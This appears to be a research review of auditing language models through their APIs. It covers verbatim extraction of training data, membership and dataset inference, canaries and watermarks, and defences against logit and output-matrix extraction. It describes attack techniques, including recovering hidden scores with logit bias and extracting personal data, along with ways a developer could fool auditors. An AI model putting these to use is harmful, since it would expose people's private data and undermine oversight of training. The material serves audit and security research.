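| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |

The effect is much larger for long passages. If the correct token ranks first at all 50 positions, with probability 0.8 each time, ordinary sampling would produce the passage about once in 70,000 tries. Always choosing the most likely token produces it on the first try. But a user can do that without seeing probabilities if the interface lets them turn off the randomness. So hiding probabilities reduces the risk as much as the estimate suggests only if the developer also restricts the sampling settings.

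Liu and colleagues measured these effects on open models, where they could set $m$ themselves. They could extract 20 per cent of a set of book passages from Llama 3.1 8B at $b = 32$, or about 4 billion tries on average. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid repeating its training text reduced this to 0.4 per cent, and adding limits on the interface reduced it to 0.03 per cent.

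The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who would accept any protected passage. With a million passages in the set, it can lose up to 20 bits, so a $b$ of 30 might offer only the protection of a $b$ of 10, about a thousand tries.

### Why hiding who was in the data is not enough

Developers often judge the privacy of training data by asking whether an outsider could tell that a record was used in training. Membership inference tests this, and differentially private training limits how well an outsider can tell. Liu and colleagues argue that neither measures the risk of verbatim output, because both compare a model that saw the record with one that didn't, whereas extraction depends only on how likely the model is to output the text.

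Suppose a model outputs a famous paragraph 42 per cent of the time after training on a protected copy, and would have done so 40 per cent of the time without that copy because other websites quote the paragraph. An outsider could hardly tell the model trained on the copy from the one trained without it, yet could easily extract the paragraph from either. Now suppose training raises the probability of an obscure paragraph from one in a trillion to one in a million. This millionfold increase could be easy to detect, but extracting the paragraph would still take about a million tries.

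The formal proof compares upper limits on the two risks, so it shows only that extraction remains possible under a privacy guarantee. The experiments are consistent with this. Training a small model on the Enron emails with differential privacy reduced extraction, but tightening the guarantee made little further difference, especially for passages of 10 tokens. The argument applies most strongly to text that is repeated or easy to predict. If a secret appears in only one record and can't be guessed, a model trained without that record would almost never output it, and a strict guarantee keeps a model trained with the record close to that behavior.

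### What an auditor could take, and what the auditor must hold

An ordinary audit includes more than enough queries to extract training text, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three quarters of a novel in 171 requests. An auditor could extract licensed articles or books the same way, or personal data such as the phone numbers and email addresses that Zhao and colleagues describe.

Confidential text is harder to extract, because the auditor may not know how it begins or recognise it when it appears. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote fluent scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but none of it counted as extraction. Someone who had not read the novel could not have told that the scenes weren't from it. Similarly, an auditor who knew the standard opening of a company's contracts could try to get a model to complete one, but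 would have trouble telling real clauses from invented ones. Unusually high log-probabilities would be a clue that a clause was real.

An auditor testing for memorisation needs the protected text, because the test involves supplying the beginning of each passage and comparing the model's answer with the rest. The estimate by Liu and colleagues also needs the rank of every correct token. To find out whether a model leaks patient notes, for example, the auditor must have the notes. The test log also becomes a second copy of whatever the model reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues took their books from Books3, kept the collection on a university computing cluster, and published full comparisons only for two books in the public domain.

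The auditor also needs similar text that the model has never seen, to tell reproduced training text from good guesses. Publication dates help identify unseen novels and Wikipedia articles, but for private records the auditor would depend on the developer to say which ones were left out of training. The developer could keep the text private by running the test itself, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's choice of passages.

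## Testing whether particular data were used in training

A model may respond differently to a record because it trained on it, even if it never repeats that record. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a particular record was in the training data. An auditor can use it to check a developer's claim, such as that no patient notes went into a model, but a competitor can also use it to find out which archives the developer licensed or scraped. According to *idSCD* (2026), which presents a white-box method for recognising training sets, the signal that supports licensing audits could also reveal commercially sensitive facts about a model's training data. Tlaie and Farrell include membership inference among the grey-box tests that outside evaluators could run to check for data leaks, so an auditor may have permission to use it.

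### How membership inference works

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text. The usual measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. If training raises the probability of each token from 20 to 25 per cent, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.39.

The simplest test flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This test can be wrong because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss in any good model, even one that was not trained on it, and a page of part numbers may keep a high loss even after training.

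Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record against its own typical loss. They train many reference models on random halves of a large data set, so that any given record is in the training data of about half the models. For each record, they fit one bell curve to the results of the models that trained on it and another to the results of the models that didn't. (They rescale the losses first, because raw losses don't follow a bell curve.) Then they query the model under test and calculate a likelihood ratio:

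$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{observed loss} \mid \text{record in training data})}{p(\text{observed loss} \mid \text{record not in training data})}$$

Suppose a patient note has an average loss of 2.8 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.7 on the note, the ratio is about 2.7, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the note as if it did not. For the legal disclaimer, the two curves would almost coincide, so the ratio would be close to 1 however low the loss.

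The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that no test catches more members at the same false-alarm rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. In practice, the auditor estimates the ratio from losses alone, and the estimate depends on having reference models that resemble the target.

### Why a good average is poor evidence

At a given threshold, a test's true-positive rate is the share of training records it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records it flags. Many papers summarise performance across all thresholds with one figure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

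Averages like this can make a useless test look useful. Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of training images and other images, and it was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48 per cent were training images. The test was good at recognising images that the model had not trained on, but that doesn't help someone prove that the model trained on a particular image.

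Suppose an auditor has 10,000 patient records and the developer secretly trained on 100 of them. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time, both for records used in training and for those that weren't, flags 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 3,960 of the other 9,900. The table compares this test with stricter ones, using the rates that Carlini and colleagues measured on their image classifier.

| Test | False-positive rate | Used records flagged | Unused records flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
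|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 40% | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| Loss | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 46% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.001% | 2 | 0.1 | 96% |

The first test adds little to what the auditor already knew, which is that 1 per cent of the records were used. Only the last test supports an accusation. It finds just two of the 100 records, but two reliable findings are enough to show that the developer broke a promise. According to *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), most of the records that anyone would test are typically not in the training data.

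### Results on large language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on Pythia models, which have public training data and up to 12 billion weights. They compared training records with outside records from the same sources. The AUC reached about 0.7 on computer code, but no test scored above 0.6 on any other kind of text, and most scored close to 0.5.

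Developers usually train a large language model on each text only about once, so a single record leaves a faint trace. Texts outside the training data also overlap with it. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32 per cent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles that were not used in training still appeared somewhere in the training data. For code the figure was 77 per cent. This overlap makes it unclear what counts as being "in" the training data. When the researchers changed a few words of a training text, the tests confidently classified it as not in the training data, even though a privacy auditor would probably still count it as a leak.

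Earlier papers had reported much better results, but many of them compared old texts with new ones. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as training records and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-training records. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia et al., 2024) replaced the benchmark's training records with older articles that the Pythia models had never trained on. A leading test still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the articles.

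Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that never queried a model. On all eight benchmarks they tested, these classifiers beat the best published results. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best published test identified 43 per cent of training records. A classifier that only counted words identified 95 per cent, and a search for dates identified 52 per cent. Even when training and non-training records were dated only a month apart, the two sets differed slightly, because scientific papers from March 2023 mention GPT-4, which came out that month, far more often than papers from February. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, counted at least ten new tests proposed in 2024 and found that most recent work relied on data collected in this way.

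These results left open whether better tests would succeed. The likelihood-ratio test is among the strongest known, but it needs many reference models, and training even one large language model is expensive. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied the test at a moderate scale, training over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 million texts each, and using 128 reference models for each test. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely helped.

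Training one small model twice on half as much data raised the test's AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, and training another for ten passes raised it to 0.80. Texts that a model saw late in training were easier to detect than those it saw early. Model size had no consistent effect when the training data grew in proportion. When the amount of data stayed fixed, training texts were easier to detect in larger models.

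The test was often wrong even about the texts it rated most likely to be training data. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 287 were not training data. Half of the candidate texts in this experiment were training data. If only one in 100 had been, about 2 per cent of such identifications would have been right. That proportion is closer to what an auditor with a list of suspected texts would face. An auditor could not have confirmed the correct identifications by getting the model to reproduce the texts, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

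Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve under the same conditions. A later benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (2026), is consistent with this. It compares 18 tests on models with public training data, using outside texts matched to the training texts, and the best test reached an AUC of 0.68. Selected mathematics texts were much easier to detect than other kinds. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), reference models are hard to build for real systems because data that resembles a huge training set is difficult to assemble.

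Commercial interfaces that return only text make the test harder, because the auditor can't see the loss. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates word probabilities from the text a model writes. It reports identifying an average of 42 per cent of training texts at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Outsiders don't know exactly what these companies trained on, so this figure depends on how well the researchers chose their training and non-training texts, and the WikiMIA results show how much a poor choice can inflate it.

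Data used for fine-tuning is much easier to detect. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, developers often train on them several times, and the model from before the fine-tuning is an ideal reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. With the earlier version as a reference, the AUC was 0.90 for one model and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 without it. A developer can partly protect its fine-tuning data by keeping the earlier version private, but a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its records can't do this, because anyone can download the reference.

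### Dataset inference

An auditor often wants to know about a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, and not about one article. Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many records. Suppose training on a text shifts its score by a tenth of the typical spread between texts. If an auditor compares one training text with one outside text, the training text will have the more suspicious score only about 53 per cent of the time. But random variation shrinks when the auditor averages over many texts. With $n$ texts in each group, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

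$$z = 0.1\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is 0.7, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 24 per cent of the time. This probability is the p-value. With 1,000 texts in each group, $z$ is 2.2 and the p-value is about 1.3 per cent.

Maini and colleagues start with a suspect set and a held-out set that comes from the same source but that the developer can't have seen. They split each set into two parts. For each text in the first parts, they calculate 52 membership scores, and they fit a simple model that learns which scores best separate the suspect texts from the held-out ones. They combine scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. They then apply the fitted model to the second parts and test whether the suspect texts score differently on average. If the p-value is below 0.1, they conclude that the developer trained on the suspect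 set.

They tested the method on the 20 parts of the Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia models. It recognised all 20 with 1,000 texts, and more than half of them with about 100. It gave no false positives when they compared two sets that the model had never seen.

A threshold of 0.1 is loose for an accusation. Even if every assumption holds, one in ten unused collections will fall below it by chance, so an auditor who checked 50 of them could expect about five false accusations. Many of the p-values that Maini and colleagues found for real training sets were as low as $10^{-30}$, so a much stricter threshold would still have detected those sets.

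Differences between the two sets are a bigger problem. If the suspect articles are slightly better edited than the held-out ones, and this shifts their scores by a tenth of the spread, 1,000 articles will give the same p-value of 1.3 per cent even if the model never trained on them. Collecting more articles makes this worse, because a larger sample lowers the p-value for any difference, whatever its cause.

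Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three methods to 25 models to find out whether developers had trained on particular test questions. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset inference did well on the Pythia models, where the held-out texts were a random sample from the same source as the training texts. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right and raised no false alarms. The researchers then used it on three sizes of the OLMo 2 model, comparing the training and test parts of two question sets, MMLU and DROP, that its makers had not trained on. The method wrongly reported that all three models had trained on both training parts, probably because the training and test parts differ in difficulty or style. Seven medical models had trained on the same set of exam questions, and the method failed to detect this in any of them.

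The other two methods don't need held-out data. One generates artificial held-out texts with a small language model. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained this generator on only 2,000 texts, a classifier could easily distinguish the artificial texts from the real ones without querying the model under test, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. With a generator trained on nearly the full data, 23 were right. The second method measures whether showing a model other examples from a data set makes its predictions better or worse. It roughly separated training sources from unrelated data, but couldn't identify which part of a data set the model had trained on.

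*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that aim to control error rates. There are separate tests for a single document, for a whole collection, and for picking out suspicious documents within a collection while limiting the share of wrong picks. The tests calibrate their error rates on documents that the model did not train on, which must be interchangeable with the suspect documents. One of the paper's four case studies uses BookTection, a set of book excerpts. Das and colleagues expected that set to have the same flaw as its predecessor, in which the books outside the training data were all newer than the training books.

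### What a test needs to count as evidence

A court or regulator would want to know how often a membership test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on the disputed data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such test can provide this false positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the disputed data and counting the false positives. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training set, and even one retraining would cost too much.

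Testing other texts that the model has never seen does not fully show how often the test would raise a false alarm about a particular text. Suppose that, because of chance events in training, the model would have a low loss on one unseen article in half of all training runs, but always a high loss on other unseen articles. Trials on the other articles would produce no false alarms, but the test would wrongly accuse the developer over the first article half the time.

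Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts has a different weakness, because publication influences other pages on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" because it was trained on reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles about the books. Comparing the published book with the version about Leo would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

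Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flagged records that closely resembled a training record but had not been in the training data. They consider an auditor who tries to show a judge that a developer unlawfully used sensitive records. The developer could discredit the auditor by showing the judge these errors, even if the accusation were true.

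Zhang and colleagues see three sound kinds of proof: long passages that the model reproduces word for word, planted marker records, and watermarks. A marker record, also called a canary, is a random string that a data owner inserts before anyone collects the data. For example, a newspaper could draw up 1,000 random strings, choose one by lot, hide it in the code of its web pages and keep the other 999 private. Later, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never trained on the planted string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. In general, if there are $N$ candidates and the auditor accuses the developer whenever the planted string is among the $k$ lowest losses, then

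$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

With 1,000 candidates and $k = 10$, at most 1 per cent of innocent developers would be accused. The auditor doesn't need reference models or any knowledge of the rest of the training set. The proof requires only that the choice was random and that the string influenced nothing else on the web, which is plausible for a meaningless string that no human reader sees. The proof shows that the model trained on text containing the string, but that text could be someone else's copy of the page.

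A watermark spreads the marker over the whole text, for example by preferring certain words according to a secret key. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting 73.4 per cent of marked training sets at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, for a model with 7 billion weights and an injection rate of 10 per cent. Dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, well above the 10 that forensic statisticians often call strong evidence. The probability of misuse also depends on the other evidence. If the odds of misuse were 1 to 100 before the test, a positive result raises the probability to about 42 per cent.

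Markers also reduce the number of records an auditor needs. *LexiMark* (2025), which replaces selected words with synonyms, needed only six marked and six comparison records to reach an average p-value below 0.05 on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights. Detection is harder in pre-training, where any one owner's text makes up a tiny share of the data. Zhang and colleagues cite watermarks that are detectable when 5 per cent of the training text carries them, but most publishers could not supply that large a share for a model trained on the whole web.

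### How a developer could cheat

A developer who supplies the held-out data can defeat dataset inference by handing over records it trained on and describing them as unused. The test then detects no difference between the held-out data and the data in question. The auditor should therefore get the held-out data from the data's owner, although an owner could also cheat by supplying clumsy early drafts, to which any model would assign a lower probability than to the published text.

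Dates supplied by the developer can also be unreliable. Many tests treat everything published after a model's training cutoff as unseen, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material, as Zhang and colleagues note.

A developer can also rewrite the data before training. Duan and colleagues showed that changing a few words made training texts look like texts from outside the training data, so paraphrasing a whole archive with another language model might hide its use while keeping most of its value. Cleaning software that deletes random-looking strings would remove many markers, even if the developer isn't trying to cheat. A watermark in the wording itself should survive cleaning better but may not survive paraphrasing.

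Tests that measure a model's loss rely on the probabilities that the developer's interface returns, so a developer that recognised the disputed texts could return altered probabilities for them. The ranking test gives some protection, because the auditor queries all the candidate strings in random order and the developer doesn't know which one the owner planted. But a developer that still has the original web pages can search them for the candidates and find the planted one.

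Cheating matters most when an auditor wants to confirm that a developer did not use certain data. A negative result is convincing only if the test would probably have found the data, and most membership tests on language models miss most training records. Even the watermark test with a detection rate of 73.4 per cent would miss about a quarter of marked training sets. If the auditor put the chance of use at 50 per cent before the test, a negative result would lower it only to 21 per cent. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of where training data came from remain the most reliable basis for such claims, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

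### Answering a question about one data set

A developer might accept a test of whether it trained on one author's books but not a search through its whole training set. Maini and colleagues propose using an arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, to settle such disputes. The author gives the arbiter the published text and some unpublished text from the same source. The arbiter gets grey-box access to the model, runs dataset inference and decides whether the developer used the books. The author doesn't need to see the model's probabilities, and the developer doesn't have to disclose its sources.

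One answer reveals at most one fact about the training set, but a competitor who could ask about 200 archives would learn a lot about the developer's sources. Combining archives to save questions would help little. If the competitor asked about 32 archives at once and the developer had used only one, the average shift in the scores would be 32 times smaller, and the test would need about 1,000 times as many texts to detect it. The competitor would therefore have to test the archives nearly one at a time, so a limit on the number of questions would be effective.

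The need for private held-out data also limits who can run a sound test. A competitor can't easily test whether a model was trained on a newspaper's archive, because it doesn't have the newspaper's unpublished drafts. This protection doesn't extend to public data sets with a published held-out part, such as the Pile, because anyone with access to the model's probabilities could run the test.

The arbiter could also require each claimant to submit a fixed collection of at least several hundred texts before the test. Claimants could not resubmit a collection with a few texts changed, since comparing the two answers might reveal something about those texts. The arbiter would publish the verdict but not the p-value or the score of each text. The 2026 statistical framework's test for a whole collection fits this purpose, while its test for picking out suspicious documents would reveal far more.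 Training with differential privacy would also limit how much any of these tests could reveal about individual records.

Under these rules, the arbiter could still misuse its access to test any text. The developer could prevent this by checking each text before the model scores it, but the developer would then see the author's unpublished drafts and could look up the disputed books before answering.

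Planted markers avoid much of this difficulty. An owner can test only for strings that it planted itself, so a competitor can't use them to learn about anyone else's data. The owner could deposit its 1,000 candidate strings with the arbiter in advance, and the arbiter would then need only the model's loss on them. The strings reveal nothing about the owner's unpublished work. But this method works only for data that carried a marker when the developer collected it, which excludes most of the text that existing models were trained on.

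## Withholding logits and log-probabilities from evaluators

Many of the attacks in the previous sections rely on the probabilities a model outputs. A developer can make these attacks harder by changing what the interface accepts and returns, usually without retraining the model. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. proposed most of the known restrictions in 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since adopted some of them.

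### Removing or limiting logit bias

Logit bias allowed outsiders to pull hidden tokens into the visible list, so the simplest defence is to remove it. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full set of scores without it. The later method of Ellis and colleagues works without logit bias, but it costs far more and gives only a rough estimate of the model's hidden dimension.

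Removing logit bias takes a useful setting away from customers, who use it to force answers into a fixed format, keep out unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce, which would preserve some of these uses and stop their attack. But a user who can ban tokens can still learn how the model ranks them, according to the 2026 work on rankings. This takes one query for each place in the ranking, so a full ranking of 100,000 tokens would take about 100,000 queries per prompt.

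A developer could also keep logit bias and cap the number of biased queries for each prompt. To find the hidden dimension, the number of scores a user learns per prompt must be at least as large as that dimension. At five scores per query, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would take about 820 queries per prompt, and a lower cap would stop the measurement. Carlini and colleagues note that a cap based on the model's true hidden dimension would reveal it. They add that the developer would have to count queries across all customers, because one person can open many accounts, and that a shared record of everyone's queries is a privacy risk.

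### Forbidding logit bias and logprobs in the same query

The 2024 attack cost about a tenth as much for a user who could set logit bias and see logprobs in the same query, so Carlini and colleagues suggest allowing either one but not both. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped users from combining logprobs with echo, a setting that returned the user's prompt along with the answer. The combination gave a user the probability of every token in a text of their choice from one query, which is what a membership test needs.

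This slowed membership tests but did not stop them. A user can still send the first part of an article, check whether the true next token is in the visible list, add that token and ask again. Testing a 1,000-token article this way takes 1,000 queries and about 500,000 input tokens, which would cost 50 cents at $1 per million tokens. The measurement has gaps wherever the true next token is not in the visible list.

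OpenAI made its next change in March 2024, after Carlini and colleagues had disclosed their attack. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that a bias could still change which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs that the interface returned. Another developer noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the interface now returned the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. Customers could therefore no longer use a bias to see the logprobs of tokens outside the top 20.

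This closed only the cheap route. A user who can set biases and see which token the model chooses can still rebuild the scores without logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the directions of a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. The second figure assumes eight queries per score. Repeatedly halving the range of possible biases, from 100 down to a millionth, takes about 27 queries per score, which would raise the price to around $54,000. The best method of Carlini and colleagues adjusts many tokens at once and needs only 3.7 queries per score, at somewhat lower precision, which would cut the price to about $7,600.

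These are one-off costs, because anyone with a copy of the finished map needs far fewer queries for each further set of scores. Finlayson and colleagues therefore think that removing logprobs is not enough while logit bias remains available, although they think OpenAI was relying on the slower method being inefficient.

Other settings may leak scores too. Carlini and colleagues mention temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. In the toy model's first prompt, token E trails token D by 6 points, so at a temperature of 1 the model chooses E about once for every 400 times it chooses D. At a temperature of 2, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the model chooses E about once for every 20. A user who counts the choices can work out the gap, so a developer who wants to hide the scores would have to restrict temperature as well.

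### Showing only the most likely tokens

Top-K truncation hides little from a user who can set logit bias. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much it hides from users without that control.

They imagine an interface that returns raw scores for the $K$ most likely tokens. The user knows that every hidden token scores no higher than the lowest visible one, but many sets of probabilities fit that description. To measure how far apart two of these sets can be, they use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets give to any group of tokens. It runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no possible token in common. They prove that the greatest distance between any two sets that fit the user's information is

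$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A+(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $K$ is the number of visible tokens, $\tau$ is the lowest visible score, and $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the scores $z$ of the group of visible tokens, $A$. Softmax gives each token a share of the probability in proportion to $e^{z}$, so the formula gives the hidden tokens' combined share if they all tie with the lowest visible token. At the other extreme, their share is zero. $U_K$ is the difference between these two extremes, and a user can calculate it from a single answer.

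Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the top two tokens for the first prompt, D with a score of 5 and C with a score of 4. Then $Z_A$ is $e^5 + e^4$, or about 203. The three hidden tokens can contribute at most $e^4$ each, or about 164 in total. $U_K$ is 164 divided by 367, or about 0.45, so the hidden tokens could hold between 0 and 45 per cent of the probability, compared with their true share of 10 per cent.

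If the interface returns logprobs instead, the user can work out that D has 66 per cent and C has 24, which leaves exactly 10 per cent for A, B and E. The only remaining uncertainty is how those three divide it. With a large vocabulary, the greatest distance between the possible sets of probabilities equals the total hidden probability.

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, then measured $U_K$ at 3,200 positions in text. The model has 0.6 billion weights and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

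| Visible tokens ($K$) | Mean $U_K$ for raw scores |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

These values are high because so many tokens are hidden. If $e^{\tau}$ is one ten-thousandth of $Z_A$, about 152,000 hidden tokens all tied with the lowest visible one would together hold 94 per cent of the probability. No real model behaves like that, so $U_K$ describes a worst case. The hidden tokens' actual share at $K = 20$ averaged 0.176. This is the better guide to how much probability commercial interfaces hide, because they return logprobs, not raw scores.

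Knowing the original model reduces the uncertainty further. If a user knows which public model the developer fine-tuned, and assumes that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's score by more than 1, the worst case at $K = 20$ falls from 0.908 to 0.492. If the assumed limit is 5 instead, it falls only to 0.752. The assumption can also be wrong, as fine-tuning in this experiment raised some token's score by more than 5 at 21 per cent of positions.

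The formula treats each position in a text separately. A real model's scores at different positions all come from the same output matrix, so a user who combined many positions might learn more than the formula suggests. Nie and colleagues do not determine how much more.

### What a student model learns from truncated scores

Truncation could also protect a model's abilities, because a student can learn from a teacher's scores as well as from its text. Nie and colleagues tested this with their mathematics model as the teacher. Fine-tuning had raised the share of GSM8K test questions it solved from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. They treated this gain as the teacher's private ability and measured how much of it was acquired by students that started from the model before fine-tuning.

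| What the student trained on | Test questions solved | Share of the gain acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Teacher's truncated scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Teacher's full scores on mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| Teacher's written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

Students trained on truncated scores did hardly better than students with no teacher. Students trained on full scores did much better, and those trained on 2,000 written solutions did better still. The scores showed only what the teacher expected to come next at each point in a question, so students trained on them never saw the teacher solve a problem, whereas each written solution showed every step.

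How closely a student matched the teacher's probabilities poorly predicted how much of the teacher's ability it acquired. On ordinary text, the student trained on truncated scores came 98 per cent closer to the teacher's probabilities than the student with no teacher, but it was little better at mathematics. A student trained on the teacher's full scores for Wikipedia text matched the probabilities almost as well and acquired 15 per cent of the gain in mathematics.

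These results come from one small model family and one mathematics task. The students also started from the same weights as the teacher, an advantage that someone copying a closed model would not have. When the researchers repeated the test with a teacher trained to write code, truncated scores passed on 46 per cent of the gain and full scores 44 per cent, so truncation made no clear difference. Generated code passed on all of the gain. Truncation may therefore protect some abilities much better than others, but the paper has only two examples.

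Most auditors read the model's answers, and truncating the logprobs doesn't make those answers less useful for training a copy. Adding logprobs to the written solutions raised the copy's share of the gain from 96 to 103 per cent, and the share of questions it solved from 43.0 to 45.7 per cent. If this holds for larger models, a developer who already shares full answers gives away little more ability by adding logprobs. The stronger reasons to withhold logprobs are that they can expose the output matrix and hidden prompts, and can be used to test what was in the training data.

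### Rounding and adding noise

A developer could also return every score with random noise added. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would prevent their attack but also make the scores less useful to customers. If the software drew fresh noise for each query, a user could cut the noise tenfold by sending the same prompt 100 times and averaging the scores. The researchers therefore tested noise that stays the same each time a prompt is repeated. When they added it to scores from ada, babbage and GPT-2, the output matrices they recomputed became less accurate as the noise grew. They measured only the effect on the attack, not how much noise customers would accept.

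Rounding the returned scores to one decimal place acts like a small amount of noise, typically changing each score by about 0.03. By a standard estimate for random matrices, errors of this size across 5,000 prompts and 100,000 tokens create false directions with singular values of up to about 11. Any real direction weaker than that couldn't be told apart from them, so the user would underestimate the hidden dimension. But if the user sent four times as many prompts, the singular values of the real directions would double, while those of the false ones would grow by less than a fifth. By this estimate, rounding means the measurement requires more prompts but doesn't prevent it.

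Logit bias can also undo rounding. If the interface returns a raw score as 3.1, and adding a bias of 0.01 changes the returned score to 3.2, the true score lies between 3.14 and 3.15. Coarse rounding works better against the test that identified number formats from 20 logprobs, because that test needs the exact digits.

Many developers already store their models' weights with fewer digits to save memory, but this did not hinder the attack in a test by Carlini and colleagues. They ran it on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model stored in 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries each time.

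### Adding dummy dimensions and changing the last layer

A developer can make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues propose adding extra columns to the output matrix after training, at right angles to the real ones, and filling the matching entries in the hidden vector with random numbers each time the model runs. The developer makes the new columns small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but large enough to look real.

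In the toy model, the developer could add a third column with the entries −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and multiply it by a random number for each prompt. If that number is 0.5, the scores of A and B fall by 0.05 and the score of C rises by 0.05. A user who collects enough scores then counts three directions instead of two. The researchers used this method on GPT-2 Small and made its hidden dimension look like 1,024 instead of 768.

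The user still recovers the real directions, mixed with the dummy ones. As with noise, a user could shrink the dummy directions by averaging repeated answers to the same prompt, unless the random numbers depend only on the prompt. Unlike the other restrictions, dummy dimensions give the user false information. An inspector who measured the hidden dimension to check a state's declaration would get a wrong answer, and might have no way of knowing it was wrong.

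The attack works because the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing this weakness by splitting the last layer in two, with a middle stage wider than the vocabulary and a nonlinear function in between. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this would add more than a billion weights, compared with 131 million in the output matrix of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

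Finlayson and colleagues point instead to designs without this bottleneck. Some of these models read and write single bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so each step produces 256 scores from a hidden vector that usually has more than 256 entries. The scores can then vary in every direction, so counting the directions does not reveal the hidden dimension. These designs would stop the attack completely, but the developer would have to train a new model.

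### What OpenAI and Google return now

OpenAI does not return logprobs from models that are reasoning. Its reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove the logprob, temperature and top-p settings from any request where reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none", so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, which implies that customers can still get logprobs from them by turning reasoning off.

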